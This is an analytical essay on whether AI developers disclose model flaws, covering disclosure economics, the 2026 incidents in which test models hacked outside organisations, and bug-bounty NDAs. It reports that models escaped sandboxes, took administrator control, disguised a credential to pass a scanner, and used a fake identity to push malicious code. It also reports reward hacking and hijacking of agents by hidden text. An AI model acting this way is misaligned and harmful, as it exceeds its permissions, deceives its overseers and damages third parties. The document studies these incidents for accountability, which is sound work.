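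In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $120 million if buyers know its product is safe and $40 million if they know it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and it earns $75 million. Testing brings in an average of $80 million, only $5 million more. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding a bad result, so it earns only $65 million. A firm that tests then earns $120 million half the time and $65 million by staying silent the other half, for an average of $92.5 million, which is $27.5 million more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs $20 million, the firm will run it only if the law lets it withhold a bad result.

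Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information that firms have, but voluntary disclosure may lead firms to gather more information, and they will share the favorable part. The result depends on how the problem is set up. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had found it desirable to require sellers to disclose, because the freedom to keep silent gave them too strong an incentive to investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when sellers know more than buyers before investigating, as AI developers nearly always do.

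A duty to disclose will probably deter testing less than feared, though. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, tests serve only to inform buyers and set prices. AI developers also need to find flaws in order to fix them, and they stumble on many while trying to get a model to do useful work, as OpenAI's staff did when GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions. Developers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid tests that produce only evidence of danger, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

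One remedy is to require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the right rule if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators seldom know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. An AI regulator would have the same trouble listing in advance the ways a new model might misbehave.

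Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. In the model, this removes the firm's reason to hide bad news, because customers know they will be compensated and so aren't put off. This is less reassuring for AI, because a jailbreak may hurt people who never bought anything from the developer, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

### A worked illustration

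The following model is an illustration with invented figures. It leaves out most of what makes the decision difficult, but it shows what must be true for a company to disclose less as it grows.

A company worth V knows of a flaw. If it discloses the flaw, it loses a share d of its value through lost sales, lawsuits or a lower share price. It also gains a fixed benefit b, such as goodwill from regulators or help from outside researchers. If it withholds the flaw, there is a detection probability p that the flaw comes out anyway. The company then loses a larger share w of its value and pays a fixed fine F. It discloses when the net cost of disclosure is no greater than the expected cost of withholding:

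dV − b ≤ p(wV + F).

Without b and F, V appears on both sides and cancels, so the company discloses when p is at least d/w. If exposure costs three times as much as disclosure, the company discloses whenever it sees at least a one-in-three chance of exposure. A company worth $1 billion and one worth $1 trillion make the same choice if they face the same p, d and w. Dye's model has a similar property. Smith shows that if firm values are normally distributed, neither a higher average nor a wider spread changes how often managers disclose.

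Commercial value begins to matter when b and F return, because they stay the same size while everything else grows. If p is below d/w, the company discloses only up to the value

V = (b + pF) / (d − pw).

Suppose d = 1%, w = 3%, p = 20%, b = $5 million and F = $1 million, about the maximum fine in some state AI laws. The numerator is then $5.2 million and the denominator is 0.4%, so the limit is $1.3 billion. The table compares companies of different sizes and also shows what withholding would cost if the detection probability were 40%.

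| Company value | Net cost of disclosing | Expected cost of withholding, p = 20% | Expected cost of withholding, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $6.2 million | $12.4 million |
| $1.3 billion | $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| $10 billion | $95 million | $60.2 million | $120.4 million |
| $100 billion | $995 million | $600.2 million | $1,200.4 million |

When the probability of detection (p) is 20%, the smallest company discloses and the two largest do not. A government would have to raise the fine to about $1.98 billion to make the $100 billion company disclose. Raising p to 40% would make disclosure cheaper for a company of any value, even without a fine. A fine proportional to the company's value would also work, but at p = 20% it would have to be 2% of that value.

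Suspicious customers could have the same effect. The gap between d and pw in this example is only 0.4% of the company's value. If buyers marked down every silent developer by that much, as Grossman thought they would, this company would disclose at any size.

The model predicts less disclosure as a company's value rises only because it assumes that the benefit and the fine are fixed. If customers pay a premium for a developer's candour in proportion to their spending, b grows with V and company size again has no effect on the decision. A fixed cost can reverse the result. If the $5 million benefit is replaced with a $10 million bill for lawyers, engineers and publicity, and p is 40%, a company discloses only if it is worth at least $4.8 billion. Smaller firms stay quiet because the bill is too large relative to what they would lose by exposure.

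The hypothesis that developers disclose less as they become more valuable therefore depends on two conditions. The chance of exposure must be low compared with d/w, and the rewards for disclosure, or the penalties for concealment, must grow more slowly than the company. Both conditions are plausible for misalignment signals that only a few employees have seen, but the first is doubtful for jailbreaks that many users can find.

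### How growth changes the odds

So far p, d and w have stayed the same as the company grew, which is unrealistic. A more valuable developer usually has more users, so more people will stumble on any given flaw. It also attracts more attackers, journalists and rivals. Telang and Wattal noted that outsiders reported more flaws in Microsoft's software than in Apple's partly because more people used it. They also described rivals hunting for each other's flaws. One security firm published an alert about a competitor's firewall on the day the competitor usually held its annual investor conference. All this raises p, which only has to exceed one in three in the example above.

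Employees may also reveal a flaw. Suppose 20 employees know about it, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one talks is about 18%. With 50 employees it is about 39%, enough to make disclosure the better choice. But a company can tell fewer people, and a valuable model gives it reason to tighten security. Growth can therefore lower the chance of a leak even while it raises the chance that a customer finds the flaw. If p fell from 20% to 10%, the limit in the example would drop from $1.3 billion to about $730 million.

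The chance that a withheld flaw will come out also grows over time. A flaw with a 10% chance of coming out each year has a 34% chance of coming out within four years. A company that expects to be around for decades should take that risk seriously. An executive who plans to sell shares next spring has less reason to, and so does a company that expects to replace the model in six months, provided the replacement doesn't have the same flaw.

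The share that a company loses by disclosing, d, could rise or fall. A large company with many products may lose a smaller share of its value from a flaw in one of them, whereas a company that depends on a single model could lose a good deal. Customers may also get used to bad news if every developer publishes failures with every release, so that one more makes little difference. The first developer to disclose a new kind of failure would then lose the most. If d fell from 1% to 0.5% in the example, the company would disclose at any value.

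Growth probably raises w because hospitals and banks that have built a model into their work rely on the developer's word, and the developer could lose many contracts at once if evidence emerged that it had concealed a flaw. But growth could also lower w, since customers who depend heavily on a model can't easily leave, and a developer with few competitors may survive a scandal that would have ruined it earlier. In the example, doubling w to 6% would be enough to make the company disclose, while lowering it to 2% would reduce the limit to about $870 million.

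Telang and Wattal express this last point as a formula for what a vulnerability costs a software vendor once it becomes public. The vendor pays to write a patch and bears a share λ of its customers' losses. The share depends on how willing customers are to punish the vendor, how much competition it faces and what kind of vulnerability it is. If users lose $500 million and λ is 10%, the vendor bears only $50 million. A company can therefore calculate its own interest correctly and still withhold a flaw it ought to disclose. The gap between the company's losses and the total harm is likely to be widest for the most serious flaws in AI models, because many of the victims wouldn't be customers.

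A company also makes this calculation separately for each audience. A confidential warning to another developer may cost it very little. If d is 0.1% for such a warning and w is still 3%, even a 4% chance of exposure justifies giving it. Governments are harder to predict, and after the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, a developer may assign a higher cost to telling a government about a jailbreak, even privately.

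### Evidence from share prices

Nobody has measured d, w and p for frontier developers. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks on listed companies. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) collected attacks from 2010 to 2015 and separated those the victims disclosed from those they kept quiet about until someone else found out. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, describes how some attacks became public. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of card data from Target before the retailer confirmed it. Hackers who had stolen 6.5 million encrypted LinkedIn passwords posted them online to get help cracking them, and LinkedIn then acknowledged the breach.

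When companies disclosed an attack themselves, their market value fell by an average of 0.3% in three days and 0.72% in a month. When outsiders discovered an attack that the company had withheld, it fell by 1.5% and 3.56% over the same periods. Used in the model above without adjustment, both the three-day and monthly figures give a d/w of about 20%, so disclosure would be worthwhile if the chance of exposure were above about one in five.

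Part of the gap between 0.72% and 3.56% arises because companies withheld the more severe attacks, and part may reflect punishment for concealment. Amir, Levi and Livne found that the withheld attacks were worse by both the victims' own damage estimates and an index of severity based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. Suppose a typical withheld attack would have cost 2.5% if the company had disclosed it at once. The ratio d/w would then be about 70%, and a company with a one-in-five chance of exposure would do better to keep quiet. The sample also leaves out attacks that companies successfully concealed.

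The finding that firms hide severe attacks matters more for AI than the size of the price falls. As Dye's theory predicts, firms disclose small problems but keep quiet about large ones, which makes them hard to tell apart from the many companies that have nothing to report. A developer that regularly publishes minor jailbreaks could also be withholding severe flaws, and it would still look open if judged by the number of its disclosures.

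Amir, Levi and Livne estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has occurred. The published averages give nearly the same figure. If losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the worst attack that a firm would still disclose, an average of 0.72% puts that worst attack at 1.44%. Withheld attacks cost 3.56% on average, and 40% of 3.56% is 1.42%. At that level of suspicion, investors have already marked the silent firm down by about as much as disclosure would cost it, so it gains nothing by waiting. This 40% is the chance investors give that an attack has already happened, not p, the chance that a withheld flaw comes out later. Its match with the 40% in the worked example is a coincidence.

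The threat of lawsuits can discourage disclosure or encourage it. Lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically, and Amir, Levi and Livne thought fear of them was probably the real reason companies kept quiet about attacks they called immaterial. The same fear can also affect what a company writes down. Yet high-tech firms, which the researchers assumed face a high risk of litigation, were more common among those that disclosed. Their explanation is that concealment also brings lawsuits, so the threat of litigation raises the cost of withholding. In the model, lawsuits increase both d and w, and the effect on disclosure depends on which rises faster.

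Firms that disclosed also had better governance and more analysts following them. Investors watch such firms closely, so anything they withhold is more likely to be discovered. Large companies usually attract more analysts than small ones, so this finding is some evidence against the idea that companies become more secretive simply because they are worth more. It may apply less to AI developers, because analysts can read accounts and talk to customers but can't inspect a training run.

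The study by Telang and Wattal is closer to the subject in one way, because it covers flaws in a company's own products. It examined 146 announcements of vulnerabilities in software from 18 listed vendors over about five years. On the day of an announcement, the vendor lost an average of 0.63% of its market value, or $0.86 billion. More severe flaws led to larger losses, and a vendor with no patch ready lost a further 0.8%. Investors' reactions give a vendor a reason to withhold news of a flaw until it has a fix, and a fix for a jailbreak may never be complete.

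Telang and Wattal also found that investors did not punish a vendor more when a third party had discovered the flaw than when the vendor had found it. A flaw that a third party finds is not necessarily one that the vendor had hidden, so this result doesn't show that d and w are equal. If they were, a company would withhold any flaw that wasn't certain to be exposed. But investors can seldom tell from the announcement whether the vendor already knew, so a vendor that hid a flaw may escape the penalty for concealment even after the flaw becomes public.

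## The 2026 intrusions by models under test, and how they became public

Between April and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the open internet during testing and broke into real organisations' computer systems. None of the companies had intended this, and each had to decide whom to tell. Because they faced similar decisions within a few weeks of each other, their choices are easier to compare than most other evidence on disclosure.

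### From the first warning to the public statement

The fullest account of the OpenAI case is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed AI agents communicating with each other in an unplanned way and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and those on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

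On 5 July another alert led staff to a more serious problem. Agents had gained administrator-level control of software that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI took the software offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the evaluations the next day.

By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but said it didn't know which model was behind it. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

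OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led to a new investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its evidence included the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

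In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. It did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July, which came out in August, first in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in the technical report. At the conference, OpenAI also revealed that its agents had breached its own systems (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

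The other affected parties also became known gradually. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four other services, which it didn't name. The press identified one affected party, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left its system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. In the August report OpenAI still referred to another service only as "Organization 1". A developer may have good reason to leave out a victim's name, since publishing it could embarrass the victim or attract other attackers.

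### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious case, a Claude model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

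All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for several developers. A configuration error had left its test machines connected to the internet, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew until Anthropic's review. OpenAI disclosed in early August that one of its models had broken into a real website during another Irregular test.

On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked a company during a test with Irregular. Mann reported the hack in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta blamed an error by Irregular and did not name the victim. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called this "Meta's disclosure", although Meta was confirming a leak.

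When journalists asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected, its spokesperson told The Record that the investigation was continuing and declined to give further details. Google was another affected client. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Irregular then said it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It must therefore have known about Google when it declined to answer.

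Google had contacted the three companies but decided not to tell the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who has kept a running record of these cases, quoted Google's explanation to the Journal that its model had done the companies no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined that they were real. Anthropic's newest model had also stopped once it recognised a real target, but Anthropic published that incident.

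| Developer and victim | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI's statement, after the victim had announced the attack |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own account |
| Meta, one company | By late July | Late July | 5 August | A leak, which Meta confirmed |
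| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | A newspaper's inquiry |

Meta's dates assume that it was one of the laboratories Irregular notified in late July.

### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in its own evaluations. From 25 to 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges with internet access deliberately switched on, and found that agents had taken unauthorised action online in 19 of them. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for it. The institute said it knew of no resulting harm.

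It first reported the incident on 4 August, a week after the tests ended, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Longer analyses followed in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute described replaying the scenario and telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

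Anthropic's assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In its July post, Anthropic had been milder about its own three incidents, which it considered closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. The model had less of an excuse in the British case, because nobody had told it that it was offline. But Anthropic also could not have kept this case secret, because the institute held the transcripts and a member of the public had warned during the attack that the code was malicious.

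### Did OpenAI disclose because it had to?

By 20 July, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, announced it, reported it to law enforcement and collected evidence that included the name of an OpenAI server. The probability that OpenAI's role would be discovered was therefore probably close to 100%. A company that cared only about its own value would also have disclosed at that point, so OpenAI's statement of 21 July is weak evidence of what it would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

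The takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July is a better test of whether a developer will disclose, because no outsider had seen it. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability within a day, so JFrog could start on a fix. It took about a month to tell the public that its agents had seized control of part of its research network, and by then the Hugging Face intrusion had made the subject unavoidable. A public warning in early July could have helped other developers running similar tests.

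But OpenAI was more open than the threat of exposure required. It made the connection with Hugging Face by volunteering its findings, and went public a day later. California's frontier AI law did not require it to report the incident, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

The day before that statement, OpenAI had published its account of another internal model, the long-horizon model whose access it had paused. OpenAI had told this model to post the results of a test only to Slack, its internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already used its method for their own entries in a public competition. They could see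 the post without knowing that a model had escaped a sandbox to make it. The account also describes the model disguising a credential to get it past a security scanner, which outsiders would have had no sign of.

OpenAI's accounts of these two episodes are better evidence of voluntary disclosure than the Hugging Face statement, since the company could probably have kept both episodes secret. But it published neither account until it had new safeguards in place.

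In the August technical report, OpenAI also admitted to problems that outsiders were unlikely to have discovered. It found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. It also disclosed that on 19 July an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra had regained administrator access to software in the research network. OpenAI stressed that this model's later training differed from Astra's. Still, the report came out in the month before Astra's release, and a company set on protecting its launch would have been tempted to leave the incident out.

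By then, however, outsiders were more likely to obtain OpenAI's internal records than they had been in July. Earlier in the week of the report, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 21 July, OpenAI had already promised a fuller account, so the subpoena doesn't explain why it produced the report. But the subpoena may have made OpenAI more willing to include the missed warnings, which investigators could have found anyway.

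Anthropic's disclosure is harder to attribute to fear of exposure. When its staff identified the three incidents, apparently nobody outside the company knew about them. It told the victims within three days and the public within six. Disclosure had become less damaging, though, because OpenAI had already admitted to something worse. Anthropic took advantage of the comparison, pointing out that it had found its incidents through a "proactive review" and that its models had not needed a new vulnerability to get online.

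Google's conduct fits the opposite explanation. It learned of its incidents at about the time Anthropic published and knew that two competitors had disclosed similar ones, but it did not disclose its own publicly for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked. Google met the most urgent need by privately warning the victims. But customers, other developers and lawmakers did not learn during those weeks that a fourth company was affected, even though senators were already writing letters about the third.

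Google and Meta, the two companies that waited for the press, also have the largest businesses outside AI. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so an embarrassing model should threaten a smaller share of their revenue than it does at OpenAI or Anthropic. If fear of losing AI customers were the main reason for silence, OpenAI and Anthropic should have been the ones that waited. Differences in company culture, legal advice or the severity of the incidents could explain the pattern just as well as the idea that more valuable companies disclose less.

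### Withholding and failing to notice

Only Google clearly chose to withhold information, because it knew what had happened and explained why it hadn't told the public. Anthropic was silent before 23 July because nobody had looked for the incidents. The evidence had been in its stored transcripts for up to three months, and staff found the incidents about a day after they started searching.

OpenAI's silence in May and June falls somewhere between the two. Staff saw the signals and investigated the June alert, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the agents' communications in early July. Its message to Hugging Face on 17 July supports this account, since a company that suspected its own models would have had little reason to ask the victim whether its data was safe. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier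 response.

Almost all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the models' behaviour without payment. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's investigation, so their review can't confirm that the decision of 27 June was an honest mistake.

Commercial pressure can also contribute to honest mistakes, because stopping an evaluation delays research and so gives staff a reason to accept a harmless explanation for an alert. After the intrusion, OpenAI said it was deliberately slowing research to improve security. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on who decides whether to notify affected parties, but it promises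 to notify them only "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge.

An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company hid an incident or didn't know about it. In May, RubyGems suspended new registrations because someone was flooding it with malicious packages. Four months later, three independent researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents had worked much like others that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. The researchers reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems.

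Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, thought that OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its records after the Hugging Face intrusion or had found it and chosen not to contact RubyGems. He thought both possibilities were bad. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the agents' tasks had been benign, and it was still investigating on 15 September. This doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff first knew of the attack.

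The answer would also affect how to read OpenAI's statement in its 28 July update that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI hadn't yet found the RubyGems attack, its search was incomplete when it gave that assurance. If it had, it considered the attack too minor to mention by name, even though the attack had forced a public service to close registrations.

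### How many incidents stayed internal

In July, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not reported anything similar by then, but KQED cautioned that incidents might still have occurred. Within two months, Google and Meta had both confirmed incidents, and Google's had occurred in May.

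Most of the known cases came to light because of a single detection. Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic alerted Irregular, which notified its other clients. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts, and Google and Meta might never have learned what their models had done. If no victim noticed an intrusion and the developer didn't search its records, outsiders would have no leads to investigate.

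Victims can also discover intrusions by searching their own records, as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did in October. It found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits that apparently began in May. That month Anthropic disclosed further unwanted activity by its own agents but did not name the websites. Two sources told The New York Times that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's site.

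Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, most of which were designed to run offline. The British institute's rate was 19 in 122 with internet access switched on. OpenAI has described its other cases of models using exposed credentials only as "a small number", without saying how many runs it searched.

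## Bug bounties and agreements that forbid publication

The 2026 intrusions came to light largely because Hugging Face noticed one of them and was free to announce it. People who report flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such reports, may not have that freedom. Some bounties require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information and may have no end date.

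### How a bounty gives the vendor control

Suppose the biologist who got a commercial model to discuss pathogens was using an OpenAI model and wants to be paid for her discovery. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks from a three-month campaign into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. She applies with her name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whether to admit her. If it does, she signs an NDA.

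In the spring round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applied the NDA to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. If OpenAI rejects the biologist's report, she can't show anyone the correspondence and ask whether the decision was fair.

OpenAI also chooses the target. In the spring, a winning entry had to be a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The biologist's layout worked on twenty-two of her thirty questions. If it worked on each of OpenAI's questions independently at that rate, it would succeed on all five only about one time in five. OpenAI could give a smaller award for partial success at its discretion. The full reward went to the first universal jailbreak, so a second researcher with an equally good one had no guarantee of payment but was still barred from disclosing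 it.

The last step is consent to publish, which ordinary security bounties also leave to the vendor. Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its software through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for companies. In its terms of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for confirming. Anthropic also has sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists and whether the researcher acted in good faith, which is a condition of its promise not to sue. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but researchers still had to wait if it missed that target.

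Under coordinated disclosure, the finder can publish when the embargo ends, whether or not the vendor agrees. An NDA removes that option, which lowers the chance that a withheld flaw will become public. Suppose three researchers independently find the same jailbreak, and each has a 30% chance of publishing it if the company does nothing. The chance that at least one publishes is about 66%. If two of them submit it under an NDA and comply, the chance falls to 30%. For a company that would lose three times as much from exposure as from disclosing the flaw itself, staying silent has the lower expected loss once the chance of exposure drops below one in three. At OpenAI's current rates, the company would pay at most $100,000 for the two submissions.

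When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it prefers to report them through security email addresses or private reports on GitHub, and it generally doesn't take part in bug bounties. It may not need the money, but avoiding bounties also frees it from terms like those it sets for researchers who report flaws to it.

### What happened in software

Software researchers objected to such terms before AI developers adopted them. In a 2025 USENIX Security talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, the technology lawyer Albert argued that companies were undoing the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which researchers accepted a delay in return for eventual publication. Companies now steer reports onto bounty platforms and make confidentiality, sometimes permanent, a condition of submission, so researchers give up publication for a chance of payment. Albert advised researchers that courts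 would not enforce some of these restrictions and urged platforms to ban non-disclosure agreements. A researcher without a lawyer will probably still treat any signed promise as binding.

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report for Anthropic, built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation might not pay. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, TechTarget reported other complaints that NDAs deprive researchers of credit and let vendors patch flaws silently.

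Platforms and their customers defend private programmes as a manageable way to start, and the platforms can also point out that the vendor chooses the terms. A company with a small security team can invite a few experienced testers, learn to handle their reports and admit more people later. Similarly, Anthropic said it made its first jailbreak bounty invite-only in 2024 so that it could refine its processes and respond to submissions promptly. Keeping the workload manageable is a good reason to limit how many people take part, but it doesn't explain why they should stay quiet after the company has fixed the flaw.

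Even a bounty that restricts publication can make customers safer if it brings in reports the company would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Without a reward, some of the finders would probably still have reported them, and a few might have sold them to attackers.

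A company can use a bug bounty to hide a crime, as Uber did in 2016. That November, two hackers emailed Uber saying they had taken its data and demanding a six-figure payment. They had records on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. According to US prosecutors, Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000, and had them sign NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the agency ten days before the email arrived. Neither the agency nor the people whose data was taken learned of the theft until Uber's new management disclosed it a year later.

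A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. In 2025 an appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the NDA had retroactively authorised the hackers' access.

Sullivan's conviction gives executives a personal reason not to disguise a data theft as a bounty, even when hiding it might benefit the company. It is less relevant to jailbreaks, because it depended on a crime by the hackers and a live federal investigation. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards by typing questions has usually stolen nothing, so a developer that pays her under an NDA isn't hiding a theft from investigators.

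### What AI companies will accept

Reports about AI models often fall outside bounties altogether. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues surveyed, only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The finding that 27% accepted jailbreaks is based on the 11 policies that addressed them, three of which put them in scope. A different decision by one company would have moved that figure by nine points. The 90% figure for model extraction represents nine of ten policies. The survey better supports the finding that very few companies told researchers anything about jailbreaks.

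Among companies that excluded some kind of AI vulnerability, eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited trouble reproducing the problem, and two said they couldn't patch it. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true if the model gives a rude answer, but if it explains how to build a weapon, the weapon can harm other people.

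Google accepts reports of model theft because its models contain sensitive intellectual property. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, but excludes jailbreaks. Both companies are therefore more willing to pay for reports of threats to their own assets than for reports of threats to other people. This fits the economic argument that a vendor bears only part of the harm caused by flaws in its products. However, model theft is also easier to define and verify than a harmful answer, which could help explain the difference.

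Seven companies changed what their policies said about AI in 2023, at least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025. Many were accepting reports of AI vulnerabilities for the first time, while the market for their products was growing quickly, so the trend doesn't fit a simple decline in openness. But a new reporting channel only shows that a company is willing to learn about flaws, and the company may still keep them to itself.

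Part of the pressure to open these channels came from government. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or include AI systems in their existing bounties. The second option let a company comply by paying for flaws in the software around a model while excluding the model's outputs. Neither option required the company to publish the reports it received.

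The companies were slow to go beyond that minimum. A year later, no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's invite-only bounty began to fill that gap, and the company said the bounty was in line with its commitments.

OpenAI went further in March 2026 by launching a public bounty for safety risks (OpenAI, 2026). It covers several risks from agents, including hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns such as the biological one. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Attackers don't need that much reliability, because a method that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once against ten users.

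OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the main programmes. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but suggests that few researchers may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may define eligible flaws narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted and rejected.

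Anthropic's ordinary bounty excludes jailbreaks too, but the company invites people to report them by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, doesn't include model testing in its list of covered vulnerabilities. Someone who emails a jailbreak hasn't signed an NDA, but it is unclear whether the company's promise not to sue covers her. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a researcher who won't join a closed programme has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that could help with weapons. Anthropic's email address helps, but it doesn't solve this problem.

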